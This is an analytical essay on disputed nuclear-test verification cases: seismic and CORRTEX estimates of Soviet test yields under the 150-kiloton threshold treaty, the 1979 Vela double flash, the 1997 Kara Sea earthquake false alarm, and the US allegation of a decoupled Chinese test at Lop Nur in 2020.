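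In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency defended the finding by saying that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and "that is why we say that it is likely" that the Soviets were violating the treaty. He treated the lack of proof of compliance as evidence of a violation.

### The seismologists' evidence

The best check on the P-wave estimates came from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock deep under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared the two methods on 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, the P-wave yields were three to four times the surface-wave yields. The two methods agreed with a correction of about 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

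One objection was that an explosion can release stress already stored in the rock, which distorts the surface waves. But the released stress also produces Love waves, which shake the ground from side to side, so analysts can detect the distortion and allow for it. A separate method relied on hot rock slowing P waves as well as weakening them. Arrival times published in Soviet bulletins for a station at Semipalatinsk also gave a bias of about 0.45.

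Lynn Sykes of Columbia University also checked the correction against warheads that the Soviet Union had deployed. American intelligence had estimated, without using seismology, that several of them had yields of 300–600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, five large tests at Novaya Zemlya before 1976 seemed to have yields of 600–800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. A correction of 0.35 to 0.4 lowered the estimates to 300–500 kilotons. This argument assumes that the Soviets tested the warheads at full yield. In January 1987, Sykes argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields.

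According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 seemed to exceed the limit if analysts used a low correction. By the same methods, about as many American tests seemed to exceed it. Random measurement error would produce this result even if both countries complied, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would measure above the limit. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, concluded from its own statistical studies that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit.

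The government raised its correction several times over the decade but kept the constants in its formula secret. In May 1986 Paul Richards, a Columbia geophysicist, told a House intelligence subcommittee that Evernden's main conclusion from 1977 had held up, and mentioned a recent change in the official position. Censors removed some of his words before releasing the testimony, so Evernden and Marsh had to guess that the government had essentially adopted that conclusion.

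The accusers still had some evidence. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest Soviet tests since 1978. They expected details of the rock or the formula to explain the excess, but had not shown this. Sykes and his colleagues got lower figures for the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986. Their P-wave estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153.

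Administration witnesses called the Office of Technology Assessment's study "flawed" at a congressional hearing. According to van der Vink and Paine, the committee asked for technical evidence and received none. Van der Vink had directed the study, so he was not neutral, but the committee's chairman made the same complaint in a foreword to the published hearing.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

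Reagan wanted to measure Soviet tests on site with an American method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. As the shock wave expands, it crushes and short-circuits more of the cable. Instruments on the surface record how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave and, from that, the yield.

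The simplest version of the calculation uses an empirical formula:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

CORRTEX estimated a test's yield from the radius of its shock wave. At any given moment, the yield is proportional to about the 5.7th power of the radius, so a 1% error in that distance becomes an error of about 6% in the yield. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that misjudging the distance by one metre could change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX was supposed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, which seismologists thought they could match once they had calibrated the Soviet site.

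In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device of between 100 and 150 kilotons at its own test site and let the other measure the explosion at close range. The first explosion was in Nevada and the second was at Shagan River on 14 September.

The Nevada result was embarrassing for Washington. Van der Vink and Paine cite a Washington Post report that CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. An American ambassador insisted that the test was clearly below the limit. He may well have been right, since the excess was within CORRTEX's margin of error, but the seismologists had wanted the same allowance for Soviet tests.

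For the Soviet explosion, Sykes cites a New York Times report that the American team measured 115 kilotons and the Soviet team 122. The official results were still classified in 1991, so these figures depend on that report. The figures agreed with the estimates Sykes and a colleague had obtained from seismic waves using a large bias correction. If the true bias was 0.4, an analyst using the 1977 correction of 0.2 would have estimated a 119-kiloton explosion at about 220 kilotons.

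One explosion could not calibrate yield estimates for the whole Shagan River test site. Sykes found that explosions in the northeast had magnitudes about 0.145 lower than explosions of the same yield in the southwest, enough to change the estimated yield by about 50%.

The Office of Technology Assessment also saw Moscow's willingness to allow such measurements as evidence of compliance, because a calibration would improve the yield estimates for past tests too. That willingness makes large-scale cheating less plausible, though the prospect of better estimates would not have deterred a government that had exceeded the limit only slightly. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging a "likely violation" and wrote that "past evidence suggested" a number of tests had exceeded the limit.

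### What the published yields showed

In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of tests conducted at Semipalatinsk between 1961 and 1972. Sykes used these yields to check his method, though they could not show whether Moscow had complied with the treaty because the tests came before it. The formula he derived without the Soviet figures was almost the same as one that included them. For two tests with published yields of 165 and 140 kilotons, he calculated 154 and 138.

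Sykes then combined P-wave magnitudes with measurements by Ringdal and Fyen (1988) and others of Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust. His estimates put only five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 above 150 kilotons, at 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170. All five were close enough to the limit for measurement error to explain the excess. He estimated 193 kilotons for a test in July 1973, when no limit applied, and was confident that it had exceeded 150. His method could therefore have identified a breach of that size.

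Estimates for single tests still varied. The table that the Office of Technology Assessment printed in 1988 gave 140 kilotons for the explosion of 27 October 1984, while Sykes later calculated 170. The overall pattern is better evidence. Soviet yields clustered around 138 kilotons, and American yields also peaked somewhat below 150, as one would expect if designers in both countries were trying to stay under the limit.

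The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that the Soviet Union regularly tested far above 150 kilotons. Sykes cautioned that the evidence could not settle whether a particular test had exceeded the limit by 10% or less. A few unintended excesses of that size would probably have fallen within the treaty's allowance. Deliberate ones would have been violations, but Evernden and Marsh thought that testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150 would have given the Soviet Union no technical advantage.

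Moscow had given Washington better evidence in the form of yields from five past tests. According to van der Vink and Paine, it had also agreed to their publication, but the American government refused to release them. The two countries finally brought the treaty into force on 11 December 1990, with a new protocol that provided for on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier.

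## The 1979 Vela flash and the 1997 Kara Sea earthquake

In the dispute over Soviet yields, everyone agreed that the explosions were nuclear tests. In two other cases, the United States had to decide whether there had been a nuclear explosion at all. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash over the southern oceans that looked like a nuclear test. A White House panel judged that a test was unlikely, but the panel was probably wrong. In 1997 American officials wrongly suspected Russia of a test after an earthquake under the Arctic seabed.

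### The double flash

The satellite, Vela 6911, belonged to a series that the United States launched between 1963 and 1970 to detect nuclear explosions above the ground. The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Israel and South Africa, the main suspects in 1979, had both joined it, so such a test by either would have violated it.

*The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017) explains why a nuclear explosion in the air produces two pulses of light. The explosion heats the surrounding air to about a million degrees and sends out a shock wave. At first the fireball brightens because it is growing. Then the light fades, because the shock front is cooling and its opaque surface hides the hotter gas inside. After a few thousandths of a second, the front starts to become transparent and light from the interior escapes in a second pulse,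 which lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries 99% of the energy. Natural events might match either the brightness or the timing of a nuclear flash, but probably not both.

At 00:53 GMT on 22 September 1979, the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a flash that dimmed to a minimum after about 5 milliseconds and reached its second peak after about 53. The timing of a nuclear flash depends on the yield, and these times fit an explosion of one or two kilotons.

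The satellite carried two light sensors, called bhangmeters, about 30 cm apart, one more sensitive than the other. An explosion on Earth, some 110,000 km away, should have produced matching readings once analysts allowed for the difference in sensitivity. The two readings were related during the first pulse just as they had been in 12 earlier nuclear explosions, but during the second pulse they were further apart than they should have been.

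### Why the Ruina panel doubted a test

At first most American experts thought the flash came from a nuclear test. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) reports that a panel of scientists sponsored by the CIA found the signals "consistent with detection of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere". Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, then appointed eight outside scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Nuclear Explosion Panel*, they were instructed to look for a natural cause or a malfunction, and to review any data that could corroborate the signal.

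The panel first met on 1 November. A White House memo of 9 November, *Evening Report* (1979), described it as already somewhat sceptical, because some non-nuclear signals resembled nuclear ones in important ways. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the flash was "probably not from a nuclear explosion".

The panel based its conclusion mainly on a mismatch between the two sensors' readings of the second pulse. The sensors were 30 cm apart and would have had nearly the same view of anything distant, so the mismatch suggested a source near the satellite. The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had hit Vela 6911 and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. It called this explanation reasonable but did not claim it was correct. The Vela satellites had also recorded about a hundred other unexplained signals, known as the "zoo".

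*South Atlantic Event* (Press, 1980) reported that the panel also gave great weight to the lack of other evidence, because every earlier signal from a nuclear explosion had come with clear corroboration. Air Force planes had found no fallout, and a report of radioactive rain in New Zealand was a false alarm. No other satellite had recorded the flash, although cloud or gaps in coverage could explain that.

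The panel concluded that the 1979 flash was probably not a nuclear test, but left a substantial chance that it was. One member said the panel had started at odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a nuclear explosion and ended at 4 to 1 against.

Some officials thought the conclusion was political. Jack Varona of the Defense Intelligence Agency called the report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". Burr and Cohen point out that a confirmed Israeli test would have put pressure on Carter to impose sanctions on Israel, six months after he had brokered its peace treaty with Egypt. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed that Israel had carried out a test. The administration had a motive, but there is little evidence that the panel acted on it. One member, the physicist Richard Garwin, had offered odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a test before joining the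 panel, and nobody has established exactly why he changed his mind.

### The evidence for a test

Wright and De Geer revived a possible innocent explanation for the mismatch, which G. H. Mauth of Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had suggested in May 1980. The sensors normally cancelled out background light, such as sunlight reflected from the Earth, but stopped doing so once a flash triggered them. The background could then rise or fall as the satellite turned, distorting the recording. In recordings of earlier nuclear explosions, this distortion typically appeared after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel cut off the recordings where it began. But tests after September 1979 showed that on this ageing satellite it could begin within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and in one case after 2, so it could have affected the second pulse of the flash.

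Comparing the flash with a recent nuclear explosion might have settled the matter, but Vela 6911 had no suitable recording. From July 1972 to March 1978, a memory fault erased the second half of every nuclear explosion signal. The panel's report did not mention the fault. Nobody has shown that background light caused the mismatch, but the possibility that it did makes the mismatch much weaker evidence against a test.

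The meteoroid theory also has problems. Solar panels covered 24 of the satellite's 26 sides, and only the six panels next to the sensors could have sent debris promptly into the sensors' view. Most of the debris from a high-speed impact on a brittle solar panel flies straight out from the surface, which here was away from that view. Nobody has produced a model in which such debris makes two pulses with the right timing.

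One of Wright and De Geer's arguments contains an arithmetic error. Of 83 unexplained Vela signals, about 39 were roughly as bright as the 1979 flash or dimmer, and three lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. If brightness and duration are independent, the chance that an unexplained signal has both properties is 39/83 × 3/83, or about 1 in 59. Wright and De Geer give it as 1 in 5,000. At the correct rate, one or two such signals among the 83 would be normal. Their better argument is that no other unexplained signal had a first pulse that looked nuclear in both sensors.

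The US Naval Research Laboratory found further evidence in underwater sound. Hydrophones near Ascension Island, in the Atlantic, had picked up a signal that the laboratory traced to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica. Science & Global Security's *Editor's Note* adds that a navy listening post in Newfoundland recorded a second signal, and that both resembled the sounds of French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The laboratory's 300-page report dates from June 1980, a month after the panel reached its conclusion, and is still classified.

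The sound's reported arrival time complicates the public account. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, the second part of De Geer and Wright's study (2018), says that the sound reached Ascension 110 minutes after the flash. Sound travels through seawater at about 1.5 km a second, so it would have covered about 9,900 km in that time. Ascension is only about 6,500 km from the Prince Edward Islands, a distance sound would cover in little more than 70 minutes. If the sound came from there, it must have taken an indirect route, perhaps by reflecting off an undersea ridge or a coast. The classified report may explain the delay, but outsiders cannot check.

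The radioactive evidence came from sheep thyroids. Nuclear explosions produce iodine-131, which collects in the thyroids of grazing animals. Lester Van Middlesworth, a professor in Tennessee, regularly tested thyroids from a slaughterhouse in Melbourne, and he found weak signs of iodine-131 in samples from 22 October and 5 and 12 November 1979. Nine months later the signal had gone from the same samples, as expected if it came from iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days.

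De Geer and Wright calculated that the iodine peak in the 22 October sample was 3.2 standard deviations above the background. Random noise alone would produce a peak that high about once in 1,500 measurements. The signal was weak partly because Van Middlesworth measured the sample on 12 November, 51 days after the flash, when only about 1.2% of any iodine-131 from it would have remained (the half-life is 8.025 days). Winds could have carried fallout from the Prince Edward Islands to southern Australia. Iodine-131 also has medical uses and can escape from reactors, so its presence does not by itself prove a nuclear test.

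The upper-atmosphere evidence was the least helpful. About two minutes after the flash, the TIROS-N weather satellite flew through an intense stream of electrons falling into the atmosphere. Hones, Baker and Feldman found in *Evaluation of Some Geophysical Events on 22 September 1979* that the stream was unusually large "but not unique".

A nuclear test is now the most likely explanation. Someone who accepted odds of 4 to 1 against a test in 1980 would need the sound and iodine evidence together to be 12 times as likely after a test as without one to reach odds of 3 to 1 in favour (1/4 × 12 = 3). If the published accounts are accurate, the evidence probably meets that standard, and the work on background light makes the original odds of a test look too low. But the two main reanalyses have the same authors, and the sound evidence depends on summaries of a secret report. Burr and Cohen, who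 also believe there was a test, describe the debate as "somewhat inconclusive".

The case against a particular country is weaker. Israel is the leading suspect, possibly with South African help, because American specialists thought South Africa lacked the expertise to build such a small bomb. The public evidence of Israeli responsibility is mostly circumstantial or second-hand.

### The alarm over Novaya Zemlya

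In September 1996 the United States and Russia signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. Neither had ratified it by August 1997, but a Russian test would still have breached Russia's duty as a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in 1990 on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago.

In August 1997 American satellites photographed technicians at Russia's Novaya Zemlya test site lowering equipment into the ground, with cables running to nearby buildings. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) quotes an intelligence analyst who called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for past tests. Seismometers also recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 on 16 August.

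A prototype of the treaty's International Data Center, in Virginia, placed the tremor at sea within about an hour. A committee of specialists under the CIA then rejected the signals from Russia and Sweden because it considered the sensors there badly calibrated. The committee concluded that the tremor had probably happened at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert that went to policymakers left out this doubt and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test.

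| Date in 1997 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 16 August | Seismometers record the tremor |
| 18 August | The CIA sends out its alert |
| About 20 August | Officials meet and decide to seek an explanation; formal complaints to Russia follow |
| 21 August | Norwegian seismologists tell the Pentagon that the tremor was at sea, at least 100 km from the test site |
| 27–28 August | The story leaks, and officials speak publicly of "explosive characteristics" |
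| 4 September | A classified Air Force study puts the tremor about 130 km from the site |
| Early September | The CIA-led committee concludes that the tremor and the site activity were unrelated |
| 17 October | A White House official still calls the tremor "more likely than not explosive" |
| 4 November | The CIA publicly rules out a nuclear explosion |

### Telling an earthquake from an explosion

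Seismologists located the tremor from the arrival times of its waves. P waves travel faster than S waves, which shake the ground from side to side, so the gap between them grows with distance. Richards and Kim (1997) compared recordings of the tremor and of an earlier nuclear test at Kevo, a station in northern Finland. The gap was about eight seconds longer for the tremor. If P waves travel at about 8 km a second on this route and S waves at about 4.5, the tremor was roughly 80 km further away:

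8 ÷ (1/4.5 − 1/8) ≈ 82 km

Data from one station gives only a distance, so the tremor could have been anywhere on a circle around Kevo. A Los Alamos study, *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), added data from Spitsbergen and placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, over 100 km southeast of the test site, where the water was about 400 metres deep. A nuclear test there would have needed a large drilling operation or left traces such as radioactivity or underwater sound, and the CIA found none of these.

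Seismologists also compared the strength of the two waves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces strong P waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, which produces stronger S waves. The ratio of P to S is therefore usually lower for an earthquake, especially at high frequencies. The waves' route through the Earth also affects the ratio, so the best comparison is between events in the same area recorded at the same station.

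The best station for this, in northern Norway, was down for repairs on 16 August. Using the Kevo recordings, Richards and Kim found that the tremor had a lower P/S ratio than past nuclear explosions on Novaya Zemlya. The Los Alamos study also found that the ratio above 4 Hz matched that of earthquakes. But NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological centre, considered the ratio inconclusive in *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997).

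NORSAR also found a smaller, magnitude 2.6 tremor from the same place about four hours later. Earthquakes often have aftershocks, but an aftershock from a small nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya would have been too weak to detect. Together with the location and the two P/S ratio findings, this makes an earthquake by far the best explanation.

Some of the supposed evidence for an explosion came from misunderstandings. According to *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997), the Washington Times reported that monitoring equipment had put the event at a depth of zero, which did not fit an earthquake under the sea. Analysts had actually set the depth to zero because they lacked the data to calculate it. The newspaper also described the sudden start of the waves as a sign of an explosion, but earthquakes can produce sharp signals too.

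### How two separate events became one

The activity on Novaya Zemlya was real, and Moscow said its scientists were carrying out experiments without nuclear fission, which the treaty allowed. Technicians prepare for such experiments in much the same way as for a nuclear test, and the United States was doing similar work in Nevada.

The preparations justified examining any nearby tremor closely, but they could not show that a tremor 130 km away was a test. They also seem to have made analysts too willing to place it at the site. A Pentagon official told Smith that the intelligence agencies had been "leaning forward and spring-loaded" to reach that conclusion. The analysts thought the tremor's timing matched the punctuality of past Russian tests, although it occurred at about eleven minutes past the hour, according to NORSAR's recordings.

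Coincidences of this kind are not very rare. Sykes counted five small earthquakes on or near Novaya Zemlya in the 11 years from August 1986. At that rate, the chance of one in any fortnight is about 1.7%. If the site were busy for ten separate fortnights, the chance of at least one coincidence would be about 16%. A similar coincidence occurred in the United States on 12 September, when a magnitude 4 earthquake struck directly under the Nevada test site around the time American scientists were preparing one of their experiments.

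Defense Department officials had also treated three of the four earlier earthquakes as suspicious or unexplained. One of those, a tiny earthquake in January 1996, took place more than 200 km from the test site, in the middle of the Arctic winter. The Soviet Union had carried out all but two of its 42 underground tests on Novaya Zemlya between late July and early November.

The United States took 11 weeks to withdraw its suspicion, partly because officials wanted stronger evidence to call the tremor an earthquake than they had needed to call it a probable test. The CIA had sent its alert on partial data, but an intelligence official later explained its reluctance to say "earthquake" to Smith this way: "We like our judgment to be based on positive evidence." The area also had few recorded earthquakes for comparison, and some officials wondered whether the hull of a scrapped nuclear submarine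 had collapsed on the seabed.

The CIA's revised conclusion also spread slowly. In mid-October, more than a month after the committee had judged the tremor separate from the site activity, Robert Bell of the National Security Council still thought an explosion was more likely than not. Defense officials had cancelled a talk in which the head of the data centre was to present evidence that the tremor was an earthquake. The centre could not issue an official correction because the treaty left it to each government to decide what had caused a tremor.

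Sykes suspected that officials had leaked the story to discredit the treaty. He pointed out that the Pentagon's Ralph Alewine had received the Norwegian analysis a week before the Washington Times quoted him on the tremor's "explosive characteristics". But those words closely match a statement that the National Security Council had prepared in case of a leak, so Alewine may only have been repeating it. The timing is stronger evidence for Sykes's complaint that the information was out of date than for his theory about the motive.

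George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, eventually asked four outside experts to review the evidence. The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) reported that they had concluded the tremor "was not nuclear" and almost certainly had no connection with the activity on Novaya Zemlya. They would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion, though one of them, the seismologist Eugene Herrin, had told Smith in October, "It's an earthquake."

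## The alleged Chinese nuclear test of June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. As with the Kara Sea tremor of 1997, the public evidence was a faint seismic signal from the general area of a test site, this time Lop Nur in western China. Outside experts have neither confirmed nor refuted the charge.

Like Russia in 1997, both countries had signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so their only duty under it was not to defeat its purpose. Each had also declared a moratorium on testing.

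### The charge and the denial

Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation in Geneva on 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired. According to the text of his speech in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including the one in June 2020, and had prepared for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons". He also said the Chinese military had hidden the explosions "because it recognized these tests violate test ban commitments".

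His colleague Christopher Yeaw said on 17 February that a station in Kazakhstan, 450 miles (720 km) from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Six days later in Geneva, he more cautiously called it "a probable explosion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He would not estimate the yield. He also declined to tell NPR whether Washington had any evidence beyond the seismic readings, as Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

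*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno cited that announcement just before accusing China. Washington therefore had a political use for the charge, which is a reason to examine it closely but does not make it false.

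### What the monitoring network recorded

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations, including the one in Kazakhstan. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said on the day of DiNanno's speech that the network had detected nothing "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the date of the alleged test (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). In a CTBTO statement (2026) on 17 February, he confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC.

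The two statements are compatible, because the network can detect an event without identifying it. It can currently identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Floyd said that these events were far below that level, and that the CTBTO could not confidently assess their cause from its data alone. The data therefore rule out an unmuffled test of 500 tons or more, but not a smaller or muffled one.

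The signal was much smaller than those from earlier Chinese tests. In a column published by RCTWG (2026), a tsunami-safety group in California, Lori Dengler gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for ten tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996. Even the weakest was 2.15 units above the 2020 event, so its seismic waves were roughly 140 times as large (10^2.15 ≈ 141).

If the first event was a nuclear test, the second, 12 seconds later, could have been the collapse of the cavity left by the explosion. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, an analysis for the German institute SWP, treats the double signal as a sign that this happened and claims that the signal fits neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining explosions. The seismologists do not go that far, and closely spaced jolts can also come "simply from earthquakes", according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast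 may reignite weapons testing* (2026).

The CTBTO's coordinates also put the two events about 59 km apart, but an explosion and the collapse of its cavity happen in the same place. The collapse theory therefore requires a large error in at least one location, which is quite possible. The two points lie roughly northeast and southwest of each other, while the Kazakh station is to the northwest, so from the station they differ mostly in direction. At 720 km, an error of one degree in direction shifts the estimated source by about 13 km. If both locations depended mainly on that station, an error of less than five degrees could explain the whole gap. But with errors that large, analysts could not tell from the coordinates whether the source was inside the test site or tens of kilometres away.

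### Explosion, earthquake or mine

NORSAR, the Norwegian centre that had studied the 1997 tremor, also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 9:18, but could not locate it precisely. According to Liang, the signal's P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as in many explosions. NORSAR warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when the data come from a single good station. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, thought a natural event was still possible.

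NORSAR's finding makes an explosion somewhat more likely, but comparing the waves canndistinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Yeaw responded that the signals indicated a "single fire" explosion. Mines usually set off many charges with short delays between them, which can leave a recognisable pattern. If he was right, an ordinary mining blast is less likely, but a single large chemical charge remains possible. The nuclear analyst Christopher Wright told Science that a chemical explosion of "only a few to several tons" could have caused the shaking. The test-ban treaty allows such explosions, even at a nuclear test site.

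The satellite evidence was limited. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. Their comparison makes major surface construction there during those three months unlikely, but it is little evidence for or against a test in a tunnel that was already finished, or in another part of the very large site.

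They also searched earthquake databases and found no event at Lop Nur that day. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, had also looked and found no sign of an explosion. But the routine catalogues miss many small events. Ivan Kitov, a seismologist who has worked on the CTBTO's detection methods, estimated that its reviewed bulletin for the region is complete only above about magnitude 4.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the CTBTO's data for weaker events. He used recordings of 76 known events in and around the region as templates and looked for similar wave shapes in the data for 21–23 June. Having a known shape to match makes faint signals easier to find. The search produced 30 events, 20 of them between 6:00 and 15:00. If the events had been spread evenly through the day, about 11 would have fallen in those nine hours. Kitov inferred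 that most of them came from open-pit mining and other industry.

If Kitov's times are in UTC, as the CTBTO's are, the alleged test fell within the same busy period. That makes an industrial cause plausible, but his results cannot establish one. He wrote the paper without knowing which signal to look for, and posted it on the day officials disclosed the time of the event. No analyst had reviewed the 30 detections, and the two most active spots were near opposite corners of his search area, well away from the coordinates the CTBTO gave.

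His count suggests that the two events at 9:18 were connected. At the rate he found during the busy hours, the chance of an unrelated event occurring within 12 seconds of another is about 1 in 200. The true chance is higher because his method missed some events, but a shared cause is still more likely than a coincidence. The pair could be an explosion and a collapse, an earthquake and its aftershock, or two blasts at one mine.

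### How a cavity hides an explosion

When a nuclear device explodes in a tightly packed hole, the shock crushes the surrounding rock and sends strong seismic waves outward. In a large cavity, the hot gas expands and loses pressure before it reaches the walls. The rock moves much less, so the explosion looks smaller from a distance. This is called decoupling, and both the United States and the Soviet Union tried it before they stopped testing.

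The effect of decoupling depends on the rock and the shape of the cavity. According to Liang's summary of a 2012 National Academies of Sciences report, the largest recorded reduction was by a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the expected factor in other rock is 20 to 40. Kitov cites a factor of about 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities. Rodgers and Bermudez considered Lop Nur suited to decoupling because the area is a salt lake, but China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock, so a factor of 70 is probably too high for the site.

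Experts also disagree about how large the explosion would have been without a cavity. Wright's few tons were of chemical explosive, Rombach attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department, and Dando suggested perhaps tens of tons for a nuclear test. The table takes 5, 10 and 30 tons as examples:

| Yield if there was no cavity | Yield in a tunnel-like cavity (5–10 times) | Yield in a good cavity in rock (20–40 times) | Yield in a salt dome (70 times) |
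| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 tons | 25–50 tons | 100–200 tons | 350 tons |
| 10 tons | 50–100 tons | 200–400 tons | 700 tons |
| 30 tons | 150–300 tons | 600–1,200 tons | 2,100 tons |

The same signal could therefore have come from a few tons of ordinary explosive or from a nuclear device hundreds of times as powerful. A well-hidden test, a quarry blast and a minor earthquake would all produce a weak signal, so the signal's weakness does not favor any of these explanations.

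Rombach multiplies the 10-ton estimate by 20 to 40 to get 200–400 tons, and argues that a yield of that size "strongly suggests" a nuclear explosion. But the multiplication is justified only if China decoupled an explosion, which is part of what the United States has to prove. Without decoupling, the estimated yield is 10 tons, which chemical explosives could easily produce. Rombach does acknowledge that the evidence as a whole is inconclusive.

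Hiding a test this way is also difficult. Kitov estimated that a one-kiloton explosion would need a cavity about 20 metres in radius, with a volume of about 33,500 cubic metres. The volume is roughly proportional to the yield, so a 200-ton test would still need about 6,700 cubic metres. Radioactive gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock. The National Academies warned that the amount of decoupling would be uncertain, so China could not have been sure how much the cavity would muffle the seismic signal.

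Gas from Lop Nur, pictures of a containment vessel or intercepted conversations among weapons scientists would be much better evidence of a nuclear test than a weak tremor. American officials have not said whether they have any. China could also help, because its earthquake agency runs a large seismometer network that outsiders mostly cannot use. Paul Richards, a seismologist who studied the 1997 tremor, told Science that Chinese scientists "surely" have relevant data.

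### What counts as a nuclear explosion

Even with perfect data, the two governments might disagree about whether a very small test was legal. The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define "explosion". The United States applies a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any self-sustaining chain reaction.

In a chain reaction, the neutrons from one fission cause further fissions. If each fission causes an average of 0.9 more, the reaction dies out after about ten fissions for each one that started it (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10). Such an experiment is subcritical, and the American standard allows it. If each fission causes an average of 1.1 more, the reaction is supercritical and grows by 10% in every generation until the material flies apart. The term "zero yield" is slightly misleading, because a subcritical experiment also releases some nuclear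 energy, and a barely supercritical test may release very little.

Liang writes that all the parties that negotiated the treaty understood it to ban supercritical reactions. A briefing by VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, also treats tiny supercritical tests, known as hydronuclear tests, as violations. But Lewis thinks Russia and China may interpret the treaty as permitting small chain reactions (Brumfiel, 2026, *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests*). Rodgers and Bermudez write that there is no agreed definition, and want the five main nuclear powers to negotiate one. The negotiators may have shared an understanding in 1996, but they did not write it into the treaty, which makes it easier for a government to claim another reading.

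U.S. charges have become more specific since 2019. That year the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of "probably" conducting low-yield tests. The State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but did not conclude that China had broken the treaty. In its 2020 report, quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, the department raised "concerns" about China's adherence to zero yield, citing digging at Lop Nur, the use of explosive containment chambers and frequent interruptions in data from China's monitoring stations. China replied that it remained committed to the treaty (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*).

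The April 2025 report repeated that Russia had conducted supercritical tests but did not mention such tests by China, according to the Bulgarian news report *САЩ обвиняват Китай в тайни тестове на ядрени оръжия* (Trud). Yet the Kazakh station had recorded the signal almost five years earlier. A former official told CNN that the information had been declassified, so Washington may have kept the finding secret until 2026. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that analysts may also have learned more from American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023. Neither explanation rules out a political reason for the timing.

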